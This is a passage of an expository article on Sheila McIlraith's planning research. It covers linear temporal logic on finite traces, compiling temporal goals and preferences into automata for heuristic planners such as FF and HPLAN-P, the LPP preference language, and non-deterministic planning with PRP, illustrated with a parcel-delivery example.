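# Sheila McIlraith's research on temporally extended goals and preferences in planning, and its path to reward machines

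## What is a goal about a whole plan, and why was it hard for planners in 2005?

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called a planner takes a description of the world, a list of possible actions and a goal, and works out in advance which actions to take. In classical planning, the goal describes only the desired state of the world when the plan ends. From the mid-2000s, Sheila McIlraith, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, worked with students and colleagues on temporally extended goals, which concern the whole course of a plan. Such a goal might require that one event happen before another, or that a condition hold throughout the plan.

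McIlraith earned her doctorate at Toronto in 1997 under Raymond Reiter, according to her curriculum vitae. CAIAC's *Expert profile* lists six years at Stanford and one at Xerox PARC before she joined the Toronto faculty in 2004. According to her University of Toronto research page, the work on goals grew out of an earlier project on automated web service composition, in which software chains online services together. In that project, her group combined generic procedures with a particular user's constraints and preferences.

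### Classical planning looks only at the last state

The standard formalism for classical planning goes back to STRIPS, a 1971 system. In Hoffmann and Nebel's *The FF Planning System* (2001), a state is a finite set of facts, and an action consists of three such sets: its preconditions, the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. Driving a truck from the depot to a house has "truck at depot" as its precondition, adds "truck at house" and deletes "truck at depot". A planner may apply an action only in a state that contains all its preconditions. A planning task consists of the actions, an initial state I and a set of goal facts G. A plan P is any sequence of actions for which G ⊆ Result(I, P), where Result(I, P) is the state after the last action.

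That condition does not refer to the states in between. *Planning with First-Order Temporally Extended Goals Using Heuristic Search* (2006), by Jorge Baier and his doctoral supervisor McIlraith, lists some ordinary demands that the condition leaves out: deliver all the priority packages and then the regular mail, keep at least a quarter of a tank of fuel throughout, and refuel no more than three states after the last delivery. A person writing the problem could add bookkeeping facts by hand, such as "the tank has been low at some point", and require them to be false in the final state. McIlraith's group went on to do roughly this, but automatically, using automata.

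### A logic for describing traces

The first need was a precise language for such demands. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, was already available. Amir Pnueli had proposed it in 1977 for reasoning about programs, and its formulas describe infinite sequences of states. Plans end, however, so planning calls for a version that describes finite sequences, now known as LTLf. Take a trace s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, meaning the states that a plan passes through. A plain fact holds at position i if it belongs to sᵢ, "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨) work as usual, and the temporal operators have these definitions:

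- ○φ ("next") holds at i if there is a position i + 1 in the trace and φ holds there.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds at i if ψ holds at some position j, with i ≤ j ≤ n, and φ holds at every position from i up to j − 1.
- ◇φ ("eventually") is short for true U φ, so φ holds at i or at some later position.
- □φ ("always") is short for ¬◇¬φ, so φ holds at i and at every later position.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 0. These clauses come from De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013). Baier and McIlraith had used a closely related logic seven years earlier, with quantifiers ("for every package…") and a constant, *final*, that is true only in the last state. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) credits the logic to both pairs. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of robotic manipulation,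 still uses the same four operators.

Because a finite trace has a last state, some temporal formulas have surprising meanings. In that state ○φ is false for every φ, because there is no next state. On an infinite trace □◇φ means that φ recurs forever, but on a finite one, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, it means only that φ holds in the last state.

A delivery truck will serve as the example from here on. It must deliver a priority parcel, later deliver a regular one, and never run low on fuel:

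□¬low ∧ ◇(p ∧ ○◇r)

Here p is true only at the moment the truck delivers the priority parcel, r only at the moment it delivers the regular one, and *low* whenever the tank is low. Without the operator ○ inside the bracket, handing over both parcels at a single stop would be enough, because "eventually" includes the present.

Consider three traces of four states each, showing only these three facts:

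| Trace | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | Satisfies the formula? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | p | – | r | yes |
| B | – | r | – | p | no: no regular delivery follows the priority one |
| C | – | p | low | r | no: the tank runs low on the way |

In all three cases, both parcels have reached their addresses by the end and the tank is no longer low, so all three would satisfy a goal about the final state.

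### Two kinds of failure

Traces B and C fail in ways that matter a good deal to a planner. People who verify programs call a requirement such as □¬low a safety property (nothing bad happens) and one such as ◇(p ∧ ○◇r) a liveness property (something good eventually happens). Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact for infinite executions. An execution that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable point, and no continuation from that point can repair it. Any finite beginning, however, can be continued so that it satisfies a liveness property. They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, φ U ψ ("until") combines the safety property that φ does not lapse before ψ arrives with the liveness property that ψ eventually arrives.

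De Giacomo and Vardi warn that the word "liveness" does not quite fit finite traces, and they are right in the sense that a finished plan can violate ◇r by ending with the parcel still in the truck. But the distinction between safety and liveness still applies to unfinished plans, which is where a planner spends its time. Once the tank has run low, no later action can repair the plan, but a plan in which the truck has delivered nothing yet may still succeed, at least as far as the formula is concerned.

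### TLPLAN could prune but had no sense of direction

The best-known planner that worked with temporal formulas was TLPLAN, which Bacchus and Kabanza (2000) describe in *Using temporal logics to express search control knowledge for planning*. It searches forward from the initial state, trying out actions, and attaches a formula to each state it reaches. At every step it rewrites that formula into what the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. This rewriting is called progression, and its rules are short. Progressing φ through a state s gives:

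- TRUE or FALSE, if φ contains no temporal operator, according to whether φ holds in s
- ψ, if φ is ○ψ
- Progress(ψ, s) ∧ □ψ, if φ is □ψ
- Progress(ψ, s) ∨ ◇ψ, if φ is ◇ψ
- Progress(χ, s) ∨ (Progress(ψ, s) ∧ (ψ U χ)), if φ is ψ U χ

The planner progresses each part of an "and" formula separately, then simplifies the result, so TRUE ∧ ψ becomes ψ and FALSE ∧ ψ becomes FALSE. Bacchus and Kabanza proved that a trace satisfies a formula from one state onwards exactly when it satisfies the progressed formula from the next state onwards.

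Take the parcel formula along trace A. In s₀ the tank is fine and the truck delivers nothing. The first half becomes TRUE ∧ □¬low, which is □¬low again. In the second half p is false, so the bracket progresses to FALSE and leaves ◇(p ∧ ○◇r) as before. After one step, then, the formula has not changed at all. In s₁ the truck delivers the priority parcel. Now p progresses to TRUE and ○◇r to ◇r, which gives

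□¬low ∧ (◇r ∨ ◇(p ∧ ○◇r)).

The second alternative is redundant because it also requires a later r. A human reader would cross it out and keep □¬low ∧ ◇r, which means staying fuelled and delivering the regular parcel. TLPLAN simplifies formulas using only Boolean rules, so it would keep both alternatives.

Suppose the truck now follows trace C and runs low in s₂. The first half progresses to FALSE ∧ □¬low, which simplifies to FALSE and makes the whole formula FALSE. TLPLAN immediately drops the branch and all its continuations. With ten possible actions at each step and six steps left, the planner avoids searching a million sequences.

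"Eventually deliver" offers no such savings. If the truck drives back and forth between two empty streets, progression leaves the formula unchanged at every step. The formula is also the same whether the truck is one street from the address or heading out of town. Progression may also fail to detect that the goal has become impossible. Bacchus and Kabanza give the example of an action that uses up a nonrenewable resource needed for a later requirement. The formula does not become FALSE, so the search continues.

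TLPLAN's designers meant its formulas mainly as advice about how to search. In the blocks world, a standard test problem about restacking towers of blocks, they wrote rules against dismantling a tower that was already right and against adding to one that was wrong. Such advice can rule out most useless moves, and TLPLAN earned a distinguished performance award at the 2002 planning competition, according to its University of Toronto project page. But someone who understands the domain has to write the advice, and without it the search is blind. Baier and McIlraith objected that this leaves TLPLAN weak on goals such as ◇at(Robot, Home), where the formula describes what to achieve.

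### FF had direction but needed a set of facts

The fastest general-purpose planners of the time used heuristic search, guided by an estimate of each state's distance from the goal. FF, short for Fast-Forward, was the most successful fully automatic planner at the 2000 competition. It computes its estimate by solving a relaxed problem in which actions add facts but never delete any. For example, a truck that drives from the depot to a house is then at both places. Classical planning is PSPACE-complete, and so intractable in the worst case, but because nothing achieved in the relaxed problem is ever lost, FF can find a plan for it in polynomial time. FF then uses the number of actions in that plan as its estimate of the distance.

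Hoffmann and Nebel illustrate this with two goals, G₁ and G₂. Each goal takes one action that requires a fact P, and a third action produces P. The earlier planner HSP counted the steps for each goal separately, two each, and added them to get four. FF extracts a relaxed plan, in which both goals share the action that produces P, and correctly gets three. It computes this estimate for each state it considers and looks for a successor with a lower one.

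The method builds up layers of reachable facts until some layer contains every goal fact. No layer can contain a temporal goal such as ◇(p ∧ ○◇r), because it is not a set of facts. If FF were given the goal "both parcels delivered" instead, its estimate would not reflect the order, and a plan like trace B would pass. According to Baier and McIlraith, the method needed a set of facts that are true exactly when the temporal goal is. Until such a set was available, the planners that accepted temporal goals searched without heuristics.

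### Preferences and the 2006 competition

So far the parcel formula has been a strict requirement, so a plan that breaks it is invalid. Often people want something weaker. They would like the truck never to run low on fuel, but they would rather have the parcels delivered on a nearly empty tank than not at all. A temporally extended preference is a property of the trace that makes a plan better but isn't required for the plan to be valid.

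Preferences of this kind became a practical matter for the whole field with PDDL3, the language used to write the problems for the 2006 International Planning Competition. Alfonso Gerevini and Derek Long describe it in the competition's booklet, *Fifth International Planning Competition* (2006). Instead of full LTL, PDDL3 has a fixed set of operators, including *always*, *sometime*, *at-most-once*, *sometime-before* and *within* (for deadlines). Problem authors cannot nest them, and there is no "next". Gerevini and Long left out "next" partly because several things may happen at once in a plan, so the next state may reflect a change unrelated to the condition in question. PDDL3 can still express the parcel formula. "Always not low" covers the fuel, and "sometime r" together with "sometime-before r p", which requires p strictly earlier than any r, covers the order, provided that the truck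 delivers each parcel only once.

Any of these conditions can be a hard constraint or a preference. Violating a preference does not make a plan invalid. It affects only the plan's score, or metric, where an expression called *is-violated* gives the number of unsatisfied preferences under a given name. Whoever writes the problem multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, can add other terms, and asks for the lowest total. Suppose both deliveries are hard goals, running low has a weight of 10, and the wrong order has a weight of 3. Trace A then scores 0, trace B 3 and trace C 10. A truck that is low for one state adds the same 10 as a truck that is low for fifty, because a preference is either satisfied or violated.

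Weights can produce rankings that their author may not have expected. In one of Gerevini and Long's examples, a worker has three jobs to finish and would also like a coffee break, preferably with company, and time to review a paper. Each hour adds 5 to a plan's penalty, missing the company adds 4, missing the break adds 2, and missing the review adds 1. A four-hour plan that skips all the extras scores 27, a six-hour plan with a solitary break and the review scores 34, and an eight-hour plan that satisfies every preference comes last with 40. Gerevini and Long concede that weights can be awkward. For example, ensuring that a preference always outranks fuel consumption requires a weight larger than any possible consumption, which may be impossible to know. They chose numbers anyway because a competition has to rank plans unambiguously.

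Preferences are harder to plan for than a strict goal because a better plan may exist after the planner finds a valid one, so it has to keep searching. Some preferences may also conflict, and the planner then has to give up the less important ones. Baier and McIlraith observed that LTL can express all of PDDL3's preferences as long as actions are instantaneous. A planner that cannot estimate how far it is from satisfying a temporal formula therefore has the same problem with these preferences.

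## How did McIlraith and her colleagues make planners pursue such goals and preferences?

A heuristic planner such as FF needed a set of facts that are true exactly when the temporal goal is met. In 2006 Baier and McIlraith supplied those facts by translating the goal into an automaton and writing the automaton into the planning problem. This translation, called compilation, produces a classical planning problem whose goal is about the last state. Even an existing planner that doesn't support temporal logic can solve such a problem. McIlraith's group then used the same method for preferences.

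### From a formula to an automaton

An automaton reads a trace one state at a time and tracks its progress toward the goal. Baier and McIlraith's algorithm builds the automaton by much the same reasoning as progression, splitting each temporal operator into a condition on the current state and a condition on the next one. TLPLAN repeats this rewriting along every branch of its search, whereas their compiler does it once, before planning starts, and turns the possible sets of remaining conditions into automaton states.

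For the parcel formula, □¬low ∧ ◇(p ∧ ○◇r), three automaton states are enough:

- u₀, waiting for the priority delivery. The automaton can stay in u₀, and if p is true it can also move to u₁.
- u₁, waiting for the regular delivery. It can stay in u₁, and if r is true it can also move to u₂.
- u₂, both parcels delivered in the right order. It stays there. This is the accepting state.

Every one of these moves, including staying put, requires that the tank is not low. The automaton is nondeterministic, which means that it may have a choice of moves, so the compiler keeps track of all the states it could be in. It accepts a trace if u₂ is among them at the end. On the three traces from the previous section, the possible states are:

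| Trace | after s₀ | after s₁ | after s₂ | after s₃ | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (priority, then regular) | u₀ | u₀, u₁ | u₀, u₁ | u₀, u₁, u₂ | yes |
| B (regular, then priority) | u₀ | u₀ | u₀ | u₀, u₁ | no |
| C (low tank on the way) | u₀ | u₀, u₁ | none | none | no |

### From an automaton to a planning problem

The compiler adds one new fact per automaton state, say in(u₀), in(u₁) and in(u₂), and a companion fact, prev(u₀) and so on, that stores its value from one step earlier. The rule for u₁ is

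in(u₁) ← ¬low ∧ (prev(u₁) ∨ (prev(u₀) ∧ p)).

In words, u₁ is possible now if the tank is not low and either u₁ was possible a step ago, or u₀ was possible a step ago and the truck has just delivered the priority parcel. Every action gets an extra effect that copies the current values into the companion facts. At the start only prev(u₀) is true, and the new goal is in(u₂).

Rules of this kind define derived facts, which the planner infers from other facts instead of changing them through actions. *Planning with Temporally Extended Goals using Heuristic Search* (Baier and McIlraith, 2006) presented an earlier version for goals without quantifiers, which put the updates in the actions' effects. That encoding grows with the square of the number of automaton states, while the one with derived facts grows linearly.

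FF's estimate now works. When the planner builds its layers of reachable facts, in(u₂) can appear only after in(u₁), and in(u₁) requires p, which requires the truck to be at the right address. The relaxed plan therefore includes the drive and the deliveries, and the estimate falls as the truck gets closer. The estimate ignores fuel running out, because in the relaxed problem "not low" stays true once it is true. Pruning handles the fuel half of the formula. Once none of the automaton's states is possible, none can become possible later, so Baier and McIlraith suggest making "at least one is possible" a precondition of every action. The planner then abandons trace C at s₂, as TLPLAN does.

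### Quantifiers and the size of the automaton

Many goals concern every object of some type, such as "every package that is loaded is eventually delivered". Earlier compilers had to write a separate formula for each package, so the translation grew with the number of packages and worked only for that problem. Baier and McIlraith kept the quantifier by building a single automaton with a parameter x. The new facts take x as an argument, so one package can be in one automaton state while another is in a different state. The method requires any quantifier that governs a temporal operator to be at the front of the formula, and some formulas cannot be rewritten that way. Their experiments did not show the full benefit because their planner, FFX (a version of FF that accepts derived facts), expands every quantifier before it starts searching.

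The main weakness of this translation is the size of the automaton. For n separate goals ◇p₁ ∧ … ∧ ◇pₙ, the automaton needs 2ⁿ states to record which of the n events have already happened, so ten errands take 1,024 states. Baier and McIlraith address this by splitting the formula and building a two-state automaton for each errand. Ten errands then take 20 states in total, and the new goal is for all ten automata to accept. Splitting works wherever "and", "or" and "not" join whole temporal goals. It does not directly help when the list of errands is inside another temporal operator, as in "at some point collect the keys, and after that run these ten errands", so the translation is still exponential in the worst case. On the goals in their own tests, though, the automaton never had more states than the formula had symbols.

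### The comparison with TLPLAN

Baier and McIlraith tested the compilation by comparing FFX, run on the compiled problems, with TLPLAN on three standard domains. No benchmark goals existed, so they wrote their own. One goal required a robot to open every door, take objects to various rooms and finally shut the doors.

| Domain | Problems | Solved by FFX with the compilation | Solved by TLPLAN | FFX at least 100 times faster, where both succeeded |
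|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZenoTravel | 25 | 21 | 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Logistics | 23 | 23 | 17 | 8 of 17 |
| Robot | 16 | 16 | 9 | 2 of 9 |

TLPLAN ran out of memory on most of the goals until the experimenters gave it extra search advice, so its figures reflect that help. Some of FFX's plans were slightly longer, which is common with heuristic search.

Baier and McIlraith played down the result. TLPLAN searches blindly apart from its pruning, and they wrote that beating it was "expected" and that it would have been easy to contrive problems that favour a heuristic planner. The experiment shows that the new facts give a planner useful direction, but not how well this compilation compares with others that do the same, which was tested only much later.

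### Later translations

In 2015, Torres and Baier's *Polynomial-Time Reformulations of LTL Temporally Extended Goals into Final-State Goals* removed the exponential growth by using alternating automata. In these automata, one move can lead to several states that must all succeed, so a list of errands no longer needs a state for every combination. The resulting plans are longer because the planner has to insert bookkeeping actions that update the automaton between real actions.

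Another solution is to state the goal in the past tense. Pure-past LTL replaces "next" and "until" with "yesterday" and "since". The parcel goal becomes "the tank has never been low, and at some point the truck delivered the regular parcel, having delivered the priority one earlier". De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti (2022), in *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic*, gave a polynomial translation of such goals into classical planning. Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues, in *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic*, explain that the planner can look up what has already happened instead of having to guess about the future. For the parcel goal, it only has to remember three facts: whether the tank has ever been low, whether the truck has delivered the priority parcel, and whether it has completed both deliveries in order.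 The method adds no actions.

The two logics can express the same goals, but the fastest known algorithms for converting a formula from one to the other take triply exponential time. The advantage therefore goes mainly to people who write their goals in the past tense from the start. Bonassi and colleagues wrote most of their test goals this way. They took the rest from Torres and Baier's tests and translated them by hand, leaving out one family that they found no easy way to translate.

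They then compared all three compilations using the same planner, LAMA:

| Source of the goals | Problems | Pure-past LTL | Torres and Baier | Baier and McIlraith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torres and Baier's tests | 32 | 32 | 32 | 20 |
| Newer, mostly larger tests | 120 | 90 | 16 | 60 |
| Total | 152 | 122 | 48 | 80 |

Torres and Baier's method did better than the 2006 one on small problems and much worse on large ones. Even on the small problems, 94% of the actions in its plans were bookkeeping. In one domain the average plan had 349 steps, of which only about 22 changed anything in the world. The 2006 method's exponential worst case can evidently matter less than a search 16 times as deep, but it does occur. On 21 blocks-world problems with deeply nested goals, Bonassi and colleagues solved all of them with the pure-past method and only one with the 2006 compiler, which often failed to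 finish the translation.

The 2006 compiler was still a baseline in 2025. In *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning*, Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues (2025) ran it on 280 problems with PDDL3 constraints. It solved 158, while three newer compilers solved 238 to 246. Most of that gap comes from two of the seven domains, which use a kind of action effect the 2006 compiler doesn't support. In the other five, it solved 158 of 200 problems, and the newer compilers solved 165 to 173. That is a respectable result for a 19-year-old compiler, especially since it accepts nested formulas and the newer ones handle only a few fixed constraint patterns.

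Current work is extending the approach to new kinds of planning problem. Gerevini and Scala (2025), in *Planning for temporally extended goals in pure-past linear temporal logic*, cover actions with uncertain outcomes as well. Zaman and Neary (2026), in *When Automata Meet Streams*, address robots that must plan grasps and arm movements along with their tasks. Existing compilers assume a fixed list of objects, but a robot's planner keeps generating new grasps and trajectories as it searches. Zaman and Neary therefore attach the automaton updates to the general description of each action, before any objects are filled in. They also add a fact called *Valid*, which the goal requires and no action can restore. A step that irreparably breaks a constraint deletes *Valid*, so the heuristic immediately shows that the goal is unreachable.

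### HPLAN-P: searching again for a better plan

The compilation carries over to preferences almost unchanged. *A Heuristic Search Approach to Planning with Temporally Extended Preferences* (Baier, Bacchus and McIlraith, 2007) describes HPLAN-P, a planner built on TLPLAN. HPLAN-P gives each preference its own automaton and a fact that is true at the end of the plan exactly when the plan has satisfied the preference. The planner calculates a plan's score from these facts, which turn a preference about the whole trace into one about the last state.

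Standard heuristics still do not fit, because they estimate the distance to a state where *all* the goals hold, and usually no plan can satisfy every preference. One rival planner, YochanPS, first chose a subset of preferences and then treated them as goals. HPLAN-P does not have to choose a subset. It first looks for any plan that meets the hard goals, ignoring the preferences. Then it restarts the search, looking for a plan with a better score, and continues until it runs out of time or possibilities.

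In these later rounds, distance to the hard goals still comes first, and the planner uses the preferences to break ties. One of the more successful tie-breakers weighs how much a preference is worth against how soon the plan could satisfy it. Let M₀, M₁, M₂, … be the scores in successive layers of the relaxed problem, with lower scores better, and let r be a number between 0 and 1. The estimate is

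D(r) = M₀ + (M₁ − M₀) + r(M₂ − M₁) + r²(M₃ − M₂) + …

Suppose two preferences, with weights 10 and 3, are still unsatisfied, so M₀ is 13, and take r = 0.5. If the heavier one is reachable in the first layer and the lighter one in the second, D is 13 − 10 − 1.5 = 1.5. If the order is reversed, D is 13 − 3 − 5 = 5. The planner explores the state with the lower D first.

Such an estimate can be too pessimistic, which makes it what search researchers call inadmissible. If A\*, the best-known optimal search method, uses an inadmissible heuristic, the first plan it finds may not be the best. HPLAN-P can still guarantee an optimal plan because it uses the heuristic only to decide what to explore first and a separate calculation, the bound, to decide what to discard. For each partial plan, the bound gives a score that no continuation can beat, for example by assuming that the plan will satisfy every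 preference it has not already irreparably violated. If the best plan so far has a penalty of 3 and a partial plan has already incurred a penalty of 10, the planner discards the partial plan. As long as the bound is never too pessimistic, this cannot eliminate a plan better than the best one found, so the last plan found is optimal once nothing is left to explore. The search may never finish, so the proof also requires either a limit on plan length or a scoring rule under which only finitely many plans beat any given score.

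Baier and colleagues also had a tighter bound for pruning, which uses the relaxed problem to detect preferences that are no longer reachable. It helped a good deal in openstacks, a production-scheduling domain from the 2006 competition with well over a hundred preferences in some problems. HPLAN-P improved on its first plan in 18 of 20 problems with the tighter bound, compared with 2 of 20 with the simpler bound or no pruning. However, the tighter bound as implemented could be too pessimistic, so the optimality proof does not cover the version that performed best. In another domain, storage, the tighter bound made the plans about 1% worse.

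HPLAN-P came second in the competition's qualitative preferences track, behind SGPlan5, which generally solved more problems and did so faster. SGPlan5 divides a problem into parts, solves them separately and combines the solutions. It led in all six tracks for planners that did not have to find optimal plans, including tracks without preferences, so Baier and colleagues attributed its success to this general technique and suggested combining it with theirs. In 15-minute runs, HPLAN-P found a plan for only 3 of the 20 problems in the trucks domain.

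### LPP: letting people say how preferences combine

PDDL3 and HPLAN-P reduce all preferences to one weighted total. McIlraith was also working with Meghyn Bienvenu and Christian Fritz on LPP, a language that gives people more control over how their preferences combine. They first presented this work in 2006, and *Specifying and computing preferred plans* (Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith, 2011) gives the full account. In LPP, a person lists alternatives from best to worst and gives each a value between 0 (ideal) and 1 (no satisfaction).

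Their running example is Claire, who is at home and hungry. Her food preference is spaghetti (0), then pizza (0.4), then crêpes (0.5). She is also tired, so her time preference is take-out (0), then cooking without leaving the house (0.2), then a restaurant (0.7), and last cooking after a trip to the shop (0.9). She has the ingredients for crêpes but not for spaghetti. Four plans would feed her:

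| Plan | Food | Time | Rank by *lex* (food first) | Rank by *leximin* | Rank by *sum* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook crêpes at home | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4 | 4 | 2 (tied) |
| Buy ingredients, cook spaghetti | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Eat spaghetti at a restaurant | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 2 | 2 (tied) |
| Order a pizza | 0.4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

*Lex* compares the plans on food and uses time only to break ties, so both spaghetti plans rank highest. *Sum* adds the two values, so a good result on one preference can make up for a bad one on the other. *Leximin* treats the preferences as equally important. It sorts each plan's values from best to worst and compares the best ones first, then the next. The pizza ranks first with (0, 0.4), and the crêpes rank last because neither value in (0.2, 0.5) is a perfect 0.

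Many people would find that last result odd, since the crêpes are tolerable on both counts and the trip to the shop is nearly the worst possible on one. LPP can also combine preferences with an "and" that judges a plan by its worst value, which puts the crêpes second. All of these rules are reasonable readings of "I care about food and time", but no place in the ranking goes to the same plan under all of them, so the values a person supplies don't determine which plan they want unless they also choose a rule.

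Bienvenu and colleagues built PPLAN to find the best plan. It progresses the preference formulas as it searches and ranks each partial plan by its optimistic weight, the value the plan would have if everything not yet ruled out came true. The optimistic weight is never worse than the plan's eventual value, so the first plan PPLAN returns is the best within a given length. In 55 of 60 dinner problems, PPLAN examined fewer partial plans than breadth-first and depth-first search, even though those searches were given the best achievable value in advance. But PPLAN was an unoptimised prototype, and its designers acknowledge it was "not competitive" with the planners in the 2006 competition.

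They trace part of the trouble to the same weakness that TLPLAN had, which is that the search cannot measure progress toward an "eventually" condition that is still unmet. Baier and McIlraith later applied the same remedy, translating LPP preferences into automata and using look-ahead heuristics on the result. In some problems, the planner then examined about a tenth as many partial plans as PPLAN before finding the best plan.

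## What changes when actions can fail or the environment can interfere?

The planners described so far assume that every action has one known effect. But a truck may arrive when nobody is home, and a fixed list of actions has no instruction for that case. Fully observable non-deterministic (FOND) planning allows an action to have several possible outcomes. The planner is given these outcomes in advance, but the agent observes which one occurred only after acting.

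### Retrying, and the assumption behind it

Suppose that handing over the priority parcel has two possible outcomes. Either the customer takes it, or nobody answers and it stays in the truck. The planner now has to produce a policy, which assigns an action to each state the truck may end up in. Muise, McIlraith and Beck (2023), in *PRP Rebooted*, distinguish three kinds of solution:

- A weak plan reaches the goal if the outcomes happen to be favourable. "Drive there, hand over the parcel, drive on" is a weak plan.
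- A strong-cyclic plan keeps the goal reachable from every state it can lead to. "Keep trying until somebody answers" is strong-cyclic.
- A strong plan reaches the goal in a finite number of steps whatever the outcomes. No such plan exists if the truck can only ring the doorbell, because nobody may ever answer. If the goal also accepts delivery to a parcel locker that always works, driving to the locker is a strong plan.

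A strong-cyclic plan is certain to succeed only if the outcomes are fair. Fairness means that if the agent takes the same action in the same state infinitely often, each possible outcome also occurs infinitely often. The definition doesn't involve probabilities, so it covers a customer who answers the door one time in a thousand as well as one who answers every other time. If the customer has moved away, the outcomes are not fair, and the truck will keep ringing the bell without ever completing the delivery.

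Patrizi, Lipovetzky and Geffner (2013), in *Fair LTL Synthesis for Non-Deterministic Systems Using Strong Cyclic Planners*, note that the fairness assumption suits natural events better than adversaries. The assumption also allows an unintended solution to one of their test problems, in which a robot has to find a character called Waldo, who may appear in either of two rooms. The robot is meant to patrol both, but under fairness the best policy is to pick one room and keep stepping outside and looking in again, because Waldo must turn up there eventually. The researchers had to add a rule that forced the robot to check both rooms.

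### PRP: planning for the good case, then repairing

Muise, McIlraith and Beck (2012) introduced the planner PRP in *Improved Non-Deterministic Planning by Exploiting State Relevance*. PRP finds strong-cyclic plans by calling a classical planner repeatedly. It first replaces each uncertain action with one deterministic action per outcome, as if the agent could choose the outcome. The classical planner then finds a weak plan. PRP looks for outcomes that this plan does not cover, plans again from the resulting states, and repeats until no uncovered outcomes remain.

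PRP also works backwards from the goal to find which facts each step depends on. One rule can then cover every state where those facts hold, which in some domains makes the policy exponentially smaller. When PRP finds a dead end, it forbids the action that could lead there. For example, if the truck has fuel for only one attempt at a remote house, a failed attempt would strand it, so the policy must have the truck refuel first.

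PRP's successor, PR2, keeps this approach and adds a heuristic that accounts for uncertain outcomes. Muise and colleagues found that it outperformed four leading planners, including PRP, in 17 of 18 domains. Of 800 problems, PRP solved only five that PR2 did not.

### Adding temporal goals

In *Non-Deterministic Planning with Temporally Extended Goals*, Camacho, Triantafillou and colleagues (2017) combined FOND planning with the 2006 compilation. They split each uncertain action into its outcomes, added the automaton updates to each outcome separately, and then recombined the outcomes. In the parcel problem, a successful hand-over in u₀ makes u₁ possible as well, while an unanswered door leaves only u₀, so the policy can drive on after the hand-over and try again if nobody answers.

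A plan must now work for every outcome of a nondeterministic action, while the nondeterministic automaton accepts if any one sequence of its moves succeeds. The 2006 compilation already tracks every possible automaton state, so the planner never has to choose between them.

Torres and Baier's compilation, which uses alternating automata, can fail when actions have uncertain outcomes, because it makes the planner pick one side of an "or" and discard the other. When outcomes are known, the planner can pick the side that will come true. But if the goal is "at the next step, the customer either has the parcel or does not", and the only action is a hand-over that may not succeed, the planner must pick one half before the outcome is determined. The translated problem then has no solution, even though the original goal is certain to be met.

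Camacho and colleagues accepted this loss to keep the translation linear in the size of the formula. In a 2016 workshop version, Camacho, Triantafillou and colleagues had described the alternating translations as complete, meaning they preserve a solution whenever one exists. The 2017 paper proves completeness only for formulas that avoid such choices about the future. The translation based on nondeterministic automata is complete for every formula, but has the same exponential worst case as the 2006 compiler.

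### Goals that never end

Some tasks have no final state. A guard robot may have to keep returning to a room forever, which LTL on infinite traces expresses as □◇room. The corresponding machine is a Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite trace if it can visit an accepting state infinitely often while reading the trace.

Planners stop when they reach a goal, so Patrizi and colleagues added an artificial uncertain outcome to the translated problem. Whenever the automaton reaches an accepting state, either the plan ends successfully or the robot has to carry on. A strong-cyclic plan must keep the goal reachable even if the robot carries on, so the robot can always get back to an accepting state. Removing the artificial outcome leaves a controller that runs forever.

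Their method required a deterministic Büchi automaton, and some formulas have none. The standard example is ◇□p, "from some point on, p holds forever". A deterministic automaton would have to identify the step from which p always holds, but that depends on input it has not yet read. A nondeterministic automaton can switch to checking "p from now on" at any step, and it accepts if p holds forever from at least one of those steps.

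Camacho and colleagues removed the restriction by allowing nondeterministic automata. Each time the planner uses the artificial outcome, their compilation makes it commit to one accepting state and drop the others. Recording all the possible automaton states was not enough, because each visit to an accepting state might belong to a different sequence of moves that later fails. They proved that their method works for all LTL goals and solved Waldo problems with goals of the form ◇□p, which the earlier method could not express.

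### What the experiments found

Patrizi and colleagues had already shown that planners could compete with TLV, a tool that solves such problems by computing sets of winning states. With a limit of 30 minutes per problem, TLV solved 35 of 40 Waldo problems and took 1,789 seconds for 3,500 rooms. PRP solved all 40 and took 6.8 seconds for 4,000 rooms with the faster of two encodings. In a domain where a clerk serves customers, TLV took 265 seconds with three kinds of package and failed with four, while PRP solved the version with 20 in under a quarter of a second.

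The 2017 experiments on finite traces covered eleven domains, four of them with uncertain actions, and used PRP to solve the translated problems. The alternating translation took almost no time to compute, but it introduced up to ten times as many new facts as the nondeterministic translation, even though the latter is exponential in the worst case. PRP also generally took longer to solve the problems produced by the alternating translation. The policies contained similar numbers of real actions, so PRP's extra work went into bookkeeping.

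On infinite traces the results were more mixed. The comparison with Patrizi and colleagues' method used the alternating translation:

| Domain | Result for the alternating translation |
|---|---|
| Lift (serve requests from every floor) | scaled much further than both earlier encodings |
| Waldo | run times between those of the two earlier encodings |
| Clerk | solved one problem fewer than one encoding and two fewer than the other |

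In the Waldo domain, Camacho and colleagues also tried nondeterministic automata, which halved policy size and roughly halved planning time, but the translator timed out after the twelfth problem.

### When the other side chooses the outcomes

LTL synthesis makes a harsher assumption about the environment. The task is to automatically build a program that satisfies a given formula whatever the environment does. Alonzo Church posed the general problem for logical specifications in 1957, and Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner studied the LTL version in 1989. Synthesis is a game in which, each round, the environment sets the variables it controls and then the program sets its own. In the finite version, LTLf synthesis, the program wins if at some point the trace so far satisfies the formula. A specification is called realizable if the program has a winning strategy for it.

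The truck can play this game against a customer who must receive a parcel in person. In each round the truck heads for the customer's house or office, and the customer then decides where to be. The goal is

◇((house ∧ ○home) ∨ (¬house ∧ ○¬home)),

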